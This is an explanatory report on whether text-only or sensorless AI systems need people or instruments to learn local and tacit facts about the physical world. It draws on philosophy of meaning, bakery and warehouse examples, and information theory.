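# Do AI Systems Without Physical Senses Need Humans to Tell Them About the World?

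## The question and the kinds of knowledge involved

A *sensorless system* is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has no camera, microphone, other instrument or body, and that receives and produces only symbols. One example is a theorem prover, which takes in formulas and puts out proofs. Another is a text-only chatbot. Neither can look at a shelf to see whether it is empty. What can such a system still know about the physical world? What must it get from outside, and does that source have to be a person?

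An AI system can need information from the world without needing humans to provide it. A thermometer wired to a computer, for example, supplies a temperature reading that nobody has to report. In this report, *instrument* means any device that records a physical state without a person reporting it, from a thermometer to a satellite.

The answer helps determine what AI can do alone. If an AI system could work out most of engineering from mathematics and old books, it could accomplish a lot from inside a data centre without further help. Otherwise, someone or something would have to keep supplying it with observations.

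The question also matters for the future of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, predicts that general-purpose AI will automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and reports that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the losses. One reason to expect lasting demand for people is that they may have something AI systems lack. A *human complement* is a person who fills such a gap by supplying observation, handling or practical judgement. How many such jobs there will be depends partly on whether instruments and robots can fill the same gaps.

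Another question is whether advanced AI would keep depending on people at all. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She called it a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems plus the chips, power plants and robots that would let them keep making copies of themselves if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debates the point with her at length in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* He puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

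Part of their disagreement is about knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things like which settings a specific machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on that work by then, because automating it is profitable, and that capable enough systems could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. They agree on one intermediate possibility, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI system tells them. The AI system would then depend on human eyes and hands but very little on human expertise.

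### An oven that runs hot on the left

Take a bakery whose oven is hotter on its left side. Getting good bread out of it draws on three kinds of knowledge.

How heat browns bread is *general knowledge*. It applies to many ovens, and it is in books. King Arthur Baking's *how to identify oven hot spots* (2018), for example, explains that the air in a conventional oven is hottest near the metal walls, so food near the edge browns faster than food in the middle.

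The fact that this oven is hotter on the left is *local knowledge*, which means knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, illustrated it with a machine not fully employed. A manufacturer's manual won't include this fact, because even ovens of the same model have "individual quirks", according to Cook's Illustrated's *Mapping Your Broiler*. Finding out requires testing the oven. King Arthur Baking's method is to spread slices of cheap white bread over the racks, bake them at 350°F until the middle slices turn light golden, and see which ones are darker.

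The philosopher Michael Polanyi made famous the idea of *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. For example, a baker can judge by touch whether dough is ready but may be able to explain only part of how to an apprentice.

Local and tacit knowledge are hard to get for different reasons. Local knowledge, such as "this oven is hotter on the left", is easy to pass on, but someone or something first has to be in the bakery to find it out. It can also go out of date when a repairer replaces the heating element. The baker already knows how to handle the dough, but that knowledge is tacit and hard to put into words. Lee's chip factory example involves both kinds. He calls all of the workers' knowledge tacit, but a worker could write a specific machine's settings on a label. Good record-keeping would do much to support Cotra's side of the argument if most of what the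 vanished workers knew could be written down like this, but not if most of it was feel and judgement.

### Who or what could supply each kind

| | Text | Instrument | Baker | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How heat browns bread (general) | Yes, from books and recipes | Yes, through repeated measurement | Yes | Yes, through repeated trials |
| This oven is hotter on the left (local) | Only if there is a record of it | Yes, with temperature probes | Yes, from a test or from experience | Yes, if it can run the bread test |
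| Whether this dough feels ready (tacit) | In part, as rules and scales | In part, through signs such as gases | Yes | Uncertain: it needs a sense of touch and training |

Instruments can measure an oven's performance well. In *5 essential oven features for home bakers, according to our expert tests*, the British consumer organisation Which? describes baking trays of shortbread on two levels at once and measuring the browning with a digital colour reader. It also records how closely ovens keep to their set temperature, and the least accurate overheat by more than 30°C. Staff still load the trays, but nobody has to judge the colour by eye.

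The dough is a harder case and involves *codification*, which means turning local or tacit knowledge into text, measurements or recordings that a machine can use. French breadmaking has a standard form on which a trained baker scores stickiness, elasticity and other properties on a seven-level scale, from very insufficient to very excessive. In *From Expert Knowledge to Qualitative Functions*, Kansou, Della Valle and Ndiaye describe how three experts filled in tables of what affects what in mixing, and how the research group turned the tables into a program. In 80 of 81 combinations of mixing conditions, the program's predictions came within one level of the experts' predictions. This is a fair test of codification but a weaker test of whether the program predicts how dough behaves, because it compares the program with what bakers expect.

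The one failure involved dough that heats up a lot in a mixer whose arm and bowl move at very different speeds. Kansou and colleagues attributed it to incomplete or tacit knowledge. Ndiaye, Della Valle and Roussel (2009) give a plainer explanation in an earlier paper on the same model, *Qualitative modelling of a multi-step process*, which is that the experts had never tried the cases that went wrong. If so, being better at putting their knowledge into words would not have helped, because they lacked the experience. Even the rules that work need local facts, such as the temperature of today's batch.

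An instrument can also measure dough directly, without relying on a baker's description. In *Nano-Tailored Triple Gas Sensor for Real-Time Monitoring of Dough Preparation*, Genzardi, Caruso and colleagues (2025) ran a tube from a kitchen mixer to a set of gas sensors and tracked the vapours that dough gives off as it rises. The device made no errors in distinguishing unrisen dough from dough that had risen for an hour and a half. That is much easier than judging, as a baker does, that dough needs ten more minutes.

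AI systems can also learn from recordings of experts at work. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), language models extracted know-how from the conversations of expert mathematics tutors and wrote it down. The resulting explanations improved tutoring decisions and helped novices more than the experts' own explanations did. The experts supplied the knowledge without having to articulate it. Tutoring happens largely in words, so a transcript captures most of what matters, but it would capture very little of a physical skill such as kneading dough.

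A machine may also do a job without acquiring the skill. In a well-known story from management research, Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi say that the developers of a home bread machine learned from a master baker, noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it, and built his know-how into the product. Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, doubts that this happened. He argues that the designers changed the problem into one a machine could handle, much as people learned to fly only after they stopped copying birds. *The bread-making machine* (2007) reports on bread baked with and without such a machine, and concludes that it mimics only a few of the baker's actions while the people around it make up for the rest. So even if nobody can codify a skill, a redesigned process may still remove the need for a skilled person, though it may also rely on unskilled people working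 alongside the machine.

Researchers sometimes sort knowledge by how it can be obtained instead. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) separates what a language model already holds from what it can find in documents, what it can get only by asking human experts, and what nobody knows until someone runs an experiment. A fact's category depends on the model, since one model may hold a medical fact that another lacks. Finding the oven's hot side would require asking an expert if the baker has used the oven for years, and running an experiment if the oven is new. A temperature probe would find it in either case, so "only by asking" applies to a model that can consult only documents and people.

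### How a language model learns

The later evidence depends on what a language model could have learned from its training. Developers first split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the text so far is "the crust turned golden" and the model gives "brown" a probability of 0.8. If "brown" is the next word, the penalty, or *loss*, is the negative natural logarithm of 0.8, about 0.22. If the model had given "brown" a probability of 0.01, the loss would have been about 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss across a very large body of text. A model that has picked up the regularity that heat browns bread predicts recipes better, even though no one wrote that rule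 into it.

A second stage, *post-training*, shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. People can score the answers, and so can programs such as proof checkers. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before answering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* links large gains in mathematics, software and science to the extra computing power used for these steps.

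In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed after training. The model can get a fact that is newer than its training data, or that nobody wrote down, only through its input or by inferring it from what it has. The input may come from a user, a search tool, or a device.

Text also leaves things out. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a word to an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand, and the listener fills in the missing detail from experience. On this account, a model can learn from text how the codebook's entries relate to one another, but has to infer from neighbouring entries what a person would perceive. *Grounding* is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for, and philosophers dispute whether text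 alone can provide it. *Embodiment* means having a body that senses and acts. Some hold that intelligence, or at least certain kinds of knowledge, requires such a body.

### Degrees of confinement

AI systems differ in how much of the world reaches them, and the bakery shows what each step adds.

- A *formal-only system* trains and works only on mathematics, games or other domains that rules fully define, with no text about the world. A chess program that learns by playing itself is an example. Nothing in its data suggests that there are ovens.
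- A *text-trained model* is a language model that learned from human writing, and so from people's reports of the world, without images or other sensor data. It can explain browning. It knows about the hot left side only if someone tells it.
- A model with live data feeds also receives current figures, such as prices or the readings of a temperature probe. These still arrive as symbols, but once an instrument produces them the system as a whole is no longer sensorless.
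- A model with cameras could see that the loaves on the left are darker. It could not press the dough.
- A model with a robot body could, in principle, run the bread test itself, move the loaves and learn from what happens.

Most leading models of 2026 learn from images as well as text. Xie and Alanwar describe how most of these systems convert images, audio and even robot actions into tokens, which a language model then processes like any other tokens. Models trained only on text are now mainly research subjects, valuable because they show how much writing can convey by itself. A model trained on images may still be unable to see its current surroundings. One that learned from millions of photographs but has no camera in the bakery may have learned very well what a scorched crust looks like, but it has no information about which side of this oven scorches the bread.

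### What "need" can mean

Saying that AI needs humans for a task can mean that the task is impossible without people. Few tasks are candidates for this strong sense. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) suggests one in humour, music and creative writing, where part of the point is that speaker and listener share an understanding, so who is speaking matters more than the words. The paper advises considering whether to give tasks to humans where learning methods cannot recover the tacit part, and describes its proposal as speculative.

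Needing humans can also mean that a machine can do the task without people, but does it worse. Showing this requires comparing the machine with a person, and many studies compare it with something else. *The Study of an Adaptive Bread Maker Using Machine Learning* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2023) describes a bread maker that follows the baking through sensors and a camera. It produced larger loaves than fixed baking times did, but the result doesn't show how it would compare with a human baker.

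A task may also be possible without people but more expensive. Timothy Lee gives the example of a factory where a simple, durable robot does 90% of a job and a human sets the box of parts next to it. A humanoid robot might be able to carry the box too, but a person currently costs less. This kind of need lasts only as long as people are cheaper, which Lee expects to be a long time for most tasks.

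## Philosophical arguments about thinking without senses or a body

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a mind needs senses. If it does, AI systems would need a link to the world to mean or think anything at all. Several well-known arguments support roughly that conclusion. Most of them concern meaning and thought in general, though, rather than particular facts such as which side of an oven is hotter, so it matters what each would establish if it worked.

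### Learning a language from a dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines a person who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. This is hard but perhaps possible for someone who already speaks another language. Codebreakers manage something like it with ancient scripts, because they know what the world contains and what people tend to write about. For someone with no first language, Harnad thinks it is impossible. Every definition leads to more strings of characters that mean nothing to the learner, and access to all of Chinese literature would not help. He believes that any AI program that only manipulates symbols is in this position. His argument goes like this:

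1. A system that has only symbols can connect each symbol only to other symbols.
2. A symbol means something to the system itself only if it also connects to the thing it stands for.
3. So the symbols mean nothing to such a system. The people who read them supply the meaning.

Harnad proposes connecting some of the symbols to the senses. A system would first store something like the shape that a horse casts on the eye, which lets it compare one horse with another. It would then learn which features separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and attach the word "horse" to those features. If it learns "stripes" in the same way, it can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

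Only some words need to be grounded this way. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network in which each word is linked to the words in its definition. Because definitions are circular, nobody can learn every word from the dictionary alone. But someone who learns a suitable starter set of words outside the dictionary can learn the rest from their definitions. So even on Harnad's view, a system could learn most of its vocabulary from text once it had the starter set.

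John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment that Harnad himself uses to introduce the problem, also raises a difficulty for the remedy. Searle imagines answering Chinese messages by following rules for matching characters, well enough to pass for a Chinese speaker while understanding nothing. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts that Searle thought adding cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese". If Searle is right, a system with instruments understands no more than one without. Harnad holds that a sensory image is connected to its object simply by cause and effect. Some replies to him start from the fact that texts have causes too, since people write that ovens are hot partly because ovens are hot.

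### An octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) applied Harnad's problem to language models. They call the marks and sounds of language its *form*. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. The training data of a model that trains on text contains many examples of e but none of i.

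They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can only send something B used to write, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus does not know what sticks or bears are, and has nothing useful to send.

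1. Training on text alone shows a system only the form of language.
2. Form does not contain enough information to recover what it relates to outside language.
3. So a system trained on text alone cannot learn meaning, and a sensitive enough test will expose it.

The second premise is the weak one, and Bender and Koller partly concede this. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never shown a program running. They think it could not learn to execute a program. But they accept that the code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner equipped to recognise these would have partial grounding. Ordinary writing similarly pairs instructions with results, as when readers comment below a bread recipe on how their loaf came out.

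The prediction in the conclusion has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller described the bear to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) noted in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult. These answers do not strictly refute the argument, because it covers only systems trained purely to predict text, and developers had usually also trained the newer chatbots on human feedback.

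Translation is a clearer case. A model trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translations connecting them, can learn to translate between the two. Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that if such models became as accurate as ones trained on paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it might instead mean accurate translation does not require understanding. In *Can Large Language Models Think?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) considers translation without paired sentences a solved problem, at least for pairs of human languages. If each success shows only that the task never required meaning, then performance tests cannot count against Bender and Koller's argument, and the argument gives no basis for predicting what text-trained models will fail to do.

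Neither B, who is on the other island, nor the octopus can see the bear. Both know about A's emergency, including the two sticks, only from what A reports through the cable. B's advantage over the octopus is general knowledge of bears, sticks and weapons, gained from a life on land.

Xie and Alanwar describe a formal result by Merrill and colleagues that suggests where text is most likely to fall short. A learner can reproduce the meanings of some languages from assertions in text alone, if those languages are transparent in a strong sense. This can become impossible for any algorithm when the same expression, such as "this oven", can take different values in different contexts.

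### Meaning and reference from text

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. Words like "justice" refer to no object, and people can reason about a perpetual motion machine although there could never be one. Something is a postage stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. It could be made of glass, be too small to see, or consist of a barcode. In their view, known as conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, and reference is one optional part of it.

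If so, text could teach a good deal of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning meaning from text with working out gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. Gravity can be worked out this way because it produced the movement, much as human concepts produced the text. Chalmers gives the example of a very large set of questions and answers about getting around the New York subway. Learning to predict the answers would lead a model towards a map of the stations in order on each line. The model would not learn from this that a station had closed this morning.

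Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the more basic objection that many different networks of concepts are equally coherent, so relations among concepts cannot by themselves explain why a network fits this world and not some other. At least part of the network has to be connected to actual things.

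Their own account of that tie begins by separating five things that researchers call grounding. A word can connect to other words, to sensory images, to entries in a database, or to what another speaker takes it to mean. All four of these connect one representation to another. Only the fifth, *referential grounding*, connects a representation to the thing itself. Drawing on theories of how mental states come to be about things, they set two conditions for it:

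- **Information.** The state must carry information about the thing because of some causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must make use of that information.
- **History.** Learning or selection must have given the state a job that it can fail at, because a representation has to be capable of being wrong.

They argue that a text-trained model can meet the first condition through other people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it, because what they read traces back to someone who has. A language model adds one more link to that chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that models may inherit reference from the community whose words they learn.

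The second condition is harder to meet. Predicting the next token concerns only words. But many developers also train models on human ratings that reward truthful answers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives the model a task that depends on how the world is. A false answer then counts as a failure even if its wording was the most likely.

This makes senses less important than Harnad thought. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime, and a model that learns from millions of such recordings to predict what comes next. They argue that the model's words would be richly connected to sights and sounds, but that this alone would not connect them to the things people saw. They say the same of CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match pictures with captions and was not trained with any reward for truth. They conclude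 that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer to things.

The step about ratings is the weakest. Raters reward what they believe to be true, and they can seldom check in person. This matters little for well-known facts. But a rater who has never been to a particular bakery can judge a claim about its oven only by whether it sounds right, so training on that rating gives the model no information about the oven itself.

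*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful reference achieves if it is not supposed to be evidence of understanding. Successful reference provides little knowledge, either. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether it refers. A model could refer to the oven a user has mentioned and be wrong about everything to do with it. Although the chain of reports they describe runs through people, their two conditions do not mention people. A temperature probe's log would have a shorter causal path to the oven than a baker's email.

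These disputes remain open. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Thinkers that have never sensed anything

Chalmers took up the more general question of whether thought needs senses in his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association's Eastern Division in January 2023. In the published version, Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out the argument he wants to rebut:

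1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

The second premise has a long history. Thomas Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not previously in the senses, and David Hume held that all simple ideas first come from impressions. But Aquinas applied this only to human beings, and thought that angels could think without senses. Aristotle also believed that some minds could. An argument about AI works only if the premise holds for every possible thinker, and neither Aquinas nor Aristotle believed that it does.

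Chalmers begins the case for the other side with the floating man, a thought experiment by the eleventh-century Persian philosopher Avicenna. Avicenna imagines a man who comes into existence all at once, fully formed and suspended in empty space. His eyes are covered, he feels no current of air, and his limbs are spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna is sure that this man would affirm his own existence, though he wouldn't know of his limbs or any external objects. Avicenna used the case mainly to argue that the self is distinct from the body. It is flawed for Chalmers's purposes because the man has senses but isn't using them.

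Chalmers defines a *pure thinker* as a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. He doubts that any human has ever been one. Even Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could touch, smell and taste. But it seems easy to conceive of an AI system that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers relies on the principle that whatever is conceivable at first sight is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, and he looks for such reasons.

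Some theories hold that thought consists partly of sensory experience, relations to the environment, the use of tools, or processes in the body. Each has a weak version, which covers some thoughts, and a strong version, which covers all. Chalmers finds the weak versions plausible. For example, the concept of red may well consist partly of what red looks like. But only a strong version would rule out pure thinkers, which think without senses, and it is much harder to believe that the concept of two has a sensory ingredient. If all human thinking turned out to involve some hidden process that needs senses, one might refuse to call what an AI system does "thinking". Chalmers replies that it would still be on a par with thinking in most ways that matter.

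Philosophers disagree about how far conceivability is a guide to possibility, and Chalmers calls his argument "a brisk overview". Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that any existing training method would produce a pure thinker. The limits he then works out are more useful. He compares the pure thinker with a *pure thinker/talker*, which can also take in and produce language. He considers the latter a closer parallel to a language model.

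| Thought about | Pure thinker | Pure thinker/talker |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, logic, itself | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown causes of its thoughts or inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Water, Barack Obama | Only through an abstract description | Yes, through other people's words |
| Red, loud, painful | Only their structure | In part, by relying on people who have sensed them |
| Riding a bicycle | In theory, without the skill | In theory, without the skill |
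| "That", said of something in view | No | Only by borrowing a speaker's "that" |

A pure thinker could also entertain scientific hypotheses, as long as it could state them in terms of quantities and laws, but that doesn't mean it could know whether they are true. Chalmers says it could know logic, mathematics and its own thoughts, and perhaps whatever best explains those thoughts, but would lack "much empirical and practical knowledge". A thinker/talker could know much more, because it can learn from what people tell it.

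The last row of the table comes closest to local knowledge. If a baker writes "this oven runs hot on the left", a thinker/talker can think about that oven through the baker's words. It could not have singled out the oven without them. A message from any other source that identified the oven would work as well, so Chalmers has described a need for input in general.

Chalmers concludes that the argument against language models fails. Its first premise is doubtful, since text input might count as a kind of sense, and its second is false if pure thinkers are possible. He stresses that he does not claim language models think and that he has answered only this argument, not other objections, such as that they lack consciousness.

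He also asks whether senses would make a model better at tasks that consist only of text. In 2023 the evidence was that they helped very little. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with and without image input on law school exams and similar tests, and the scores were usually close. Chalmers expects powerful models to do about equally well with or without senses if they have the same information, for instance if someone describes all the images in words for the text-only model. This is plausible, but someone or something still has to take the pictures before anyone can describe them.

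### Skill and the body

Defenders of embodiment want more than a connection between words and things. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case that computers lack practical skill, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that experts do not work through rules. They see what a situation calls for and respond to it, against a background of everyday know-how that nobody could list in full. Against the AI of his day, the argument was roughly this:

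1. Computer programs apply explicit rules to facts that someone has written down.
2. Skill does not consist of applying such rules, and no list of facts captures the background it depends on.
3. So such programs cannot have skill.

The first premise does not apply to neural networks, because they learn from examples rather than from rules that people write. It still applies in part to models trained on text, since their examples are limited to what people have managed to put into words. Chalmers agrees that such models lack bodily know-how. But researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt them to control a body with brief further training, and he suggests that training on so much text has already given them much of the background Dreyfus had in mind. The sociologist Harry Collins has also disputed how much of an expert's understanding depends on having a body. Adapting a model to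 control a body still requires data that text does not provide. For kneading dough, this data might come from recordings of bakers' hands or, without a baker, from a robot's own attempts.

In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model helps with physical tasks without having the skills to perform them. The model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, like finding the apple and picking it up, and other software controls the robot's movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the model does not learn from whether the robot succeeds. The robot's body contributes nothing to the meaning of the model's words.

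The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to traditional AI's reliance on detailed internal descriptions of the world. In 1991 he argued that a robot can use the world itself as its model, sensing it again whenever it needs to know something. According to Ma and Narayanan's *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), Brooks held that intelligence requires only perception and action, and that internal representations merely make it more tractable.

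Brooks's idea works well for local knowledge, because a temperature probe stays accurate after a written note about the oven is out of date. But a probe doesn't need a moving body, so this is a better argument for instruments than for embodiment. The idea is also less persuasive for things a system cannot sense now, such as tomorrow's orders.

In a 2022 essay, philosopher Jacob Browning and AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that much of what people know is never put into words, so training on words alone, in any amount, will give a system only a shallow understanding. Chalmers quotes their view that language models have "no stable body or abiding world to be sentient of", so their common sense is only "skin deep".

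Measurements of how much information language carries partly support this. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that speech transmits about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, while the human senses take in about a billion. But the ratio overstates the loss, because most of what reaches the eye is irrelevant to any given purpose, and a language model reads far more text than any one person could. Determining how shallow the resulting knowledge is requires testing models, for example on colour words, rather than comparing bit rates.

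Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. They collect five published definitions of intelligence and extract four abilities from them: having goals, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that a system needs grounding for all of these except prediction, because it must be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones and see what its actions change. In their view, none of the four requires a physical presence, since a digital environment with consistent rules can provide the feedback.

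The argument depends largely on its definitions. Anyone who counts finding one's way around a kitchen as part of intelligence will not accept the four abilities as complete. Ma and Narayanan reply that physical intuition is not necessary for intelligence, and that a system could in principle acquire such intuition from images and sound. They concede that this would be extremely inefficient, and that a body may be the only practical way to acquire it.

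They use the sampling theorem to answer the objection that digital signals are too coarse to capture the world. If a signal contains no frequencies above f, evenly spaced samples taken more than 2f times per second are enough to reconstruct it exactly. This is a good answer for sound recordings and other measurements, but not for a system that receives only text, because a written description of a sound is not a set of samples of it.

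Ma and Narayanan's main example also includes a person. They imagine a language model that works on the internet and has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and small software tools, compares what each earns and expands the ones that earn the most. A cooperative human sets its goals, answers its questions, transfers money, completes identity checks and gets past systems that block bots. Ma and Narayanan specify that all the ideas must come from the model. In this report's terms, the person is a human complement who contributes access and legal standing but very little knowledge of the world.

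### Understanding "hot" and knowing that this oven is hot

Almost all of the arguments that AI systems lack something concern senses or a body, which an instrument or a robot could in principle provide. The main exception is Bender and Koller's point about children. Babies learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from short sessions with a live speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio, and toddlers learn words best when an adult is attending to the same object. Bender and Koller conclude that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form alone either. If that were right, machines might need people as partners and not only as sources of data. But language models became fluent without any such partner, so we can't infer much about what machines need from how children learn.

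Harnad said in a footnote that symbol grounding is strictly a problem for explaining the mind, not for AI in general. If symbols alone produce the performance that AI researchers want, the researchers have no reason to insist that the symbols mean anything to the machine, though he expected grounding to help with robotics and vision. Chalmers (2023) gave a similar answer in a March 2023 debate, in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* He said that models need sensory grounding for some kinds of understanding, but not to perform well enough on cognitive tasks. He thought that, at some point, whether they really understand becomes a question about words.

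Even if philosophers agreed that a text-trained model fully understands "hot", the model still would not know whether a particular bakery's oven is hot. A baker on holiday understands the word as well as anyone and does not know either, while a thermometer in the oven shows the right temperature without understanding anything. Philosophical argument can help to decide whether a system could make sense of the reading, but the reading has to come from the bakery.

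## What can be deduced from mathematics or from very little data

A system that gets no reading from the bakery can still reason, and people have learned a lot about the world by reasoning. Einstein, for example, developed general relativity, his theory of gravity, mostly on paper. Perhaps a powerful enough AI system could work out the state of its surroundings from mathematics alone, or from very little data.

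### What a theorem tells you about a damp pallet

Mathematics alone is the simpler case. Suppose a system has to judge whether a particular pallet in a warehouse is damp, and starts with a probability of 5%. It then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(damp | theorem) = P(theorem | damp) × P(damp) ÷ P(theorem)

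There are infinitely many primes whether the pallet is damp or dry, so P(theorem | damp) and P(theorem) both equal 1. The probability that the pallet is damp, given the theorem, is therefore 1 × 0.05 ÷ 1 = 0.05, the same as before. No theorem changes the probability of any physical fact, because a theorem is true in every world the system might be in.

A moisture sensor is different because its reading depends on the pallet. If it beeps for 90% of damp pallets and 10% of dry ones, a beep raises the probability that the pallet is damp from 5% to about 32%.

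This result assumes a perfect reasoner who already knows every logical truth, but real reasoners can learn from calculation. In 1915, Einstein calculated that general relativity implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not account for. Astronomers had known about the oddity for at least fifty years, so Einstein had no new observation, yet he rightly became more confident in relativity. *Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the standard explanation, which is that he learned the logical fact that his theory implies the old data. Philosophers disagree about whether this explanation works, because Bayesian theory normally requires people to be certain of logical truths from the start. Either way, the calculation supported relativity only because astronomers had already measured Mercury's orbit, and a formal-only system has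 no such measurements.

Similarly, in information theory, applying a fixed rule to data cannot add information as Claude Shannon defined it in 1948. AlphaZero seems to conflict with this result, because the program started with little more than the rules of chess, played against itself and ended up with megabytes of strategy. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the apparent conflict to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess already contain all of chess strategy. An observer with limited power has to compute the strategy, and can gain a lot of usable knowledge by doing so.

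Researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 rounds of a simple updating rule. Under one rule, the models learned the pattern almost at once. Under another, the output looked random and they made no progress. Under a third, they kept improving as they picked up partial regularities. In all three cases, the rule and the starting row determined the answer, so it could be computed from them. Which pallets are damp can't be computed from arithmetic or the rules of chess, because neither determines it.

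### How many observations reasoning can save

Reasoning can greatly reduce how much a system has to observe. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a warehouse has 1,000 pallets and each is as likely to be damp as dry, finding out which are damp takes 1,000 bits.

Now suppose the system knows that each pallet has only a 5% chance of being damp, independently of the others. The information needed per pallet is then

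−0.05 × log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits,

or about 286 bits for the whole warehouse. Inspecting the pallets one at a time would still take about 1,000 inspections, because most would only confirm that a dry pallet is dry. It is more efficient to test groups, for example by sampling the air around 13 pallets at once. The chance that all 13 are dry is 51%, so each such test yields nearly a full bit. But no series of yes-or-no tests can average fewer than 286.

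| What the system knows beforehand | Bits still needed |
|---|---|
| Each pallet is as likely damp as dry | 1,000 |
| Each pallet has a 5% chance of being damp | 286 |
| Each pallet has a 1% chance of being damp | 81 |
| A leak has soaked exactly one of 20 equal blocks of pallets | 4.3 |
| The leak is above block 7 | 0 |

If the system knows that a leak has soaked a single block, five yes-or-no answers are always enough to find the block, compared with 1,000 otherwise. The last row shows zero only because someone or something has already found the leak. The knowledge behind the other reductions, such as how often pallets get damp, also came from earlier observations.

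### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known case for extreme inference from little data is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars start to change in brightness, one per second, and over a month and a half they deliver about 4.2 million bits. Scientists work out that the bits form a grid, and years of study leave them with two theories. The grid either is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or shows a cellular automaton, a pattern that evolves by simple rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. The third grid forces a major revision of the physics, and from the fifth onwards the scientists see roughly what they expect.

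Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information available to his senses. He claims that a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person) watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame. General relativity might not be its leading theory, but it would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

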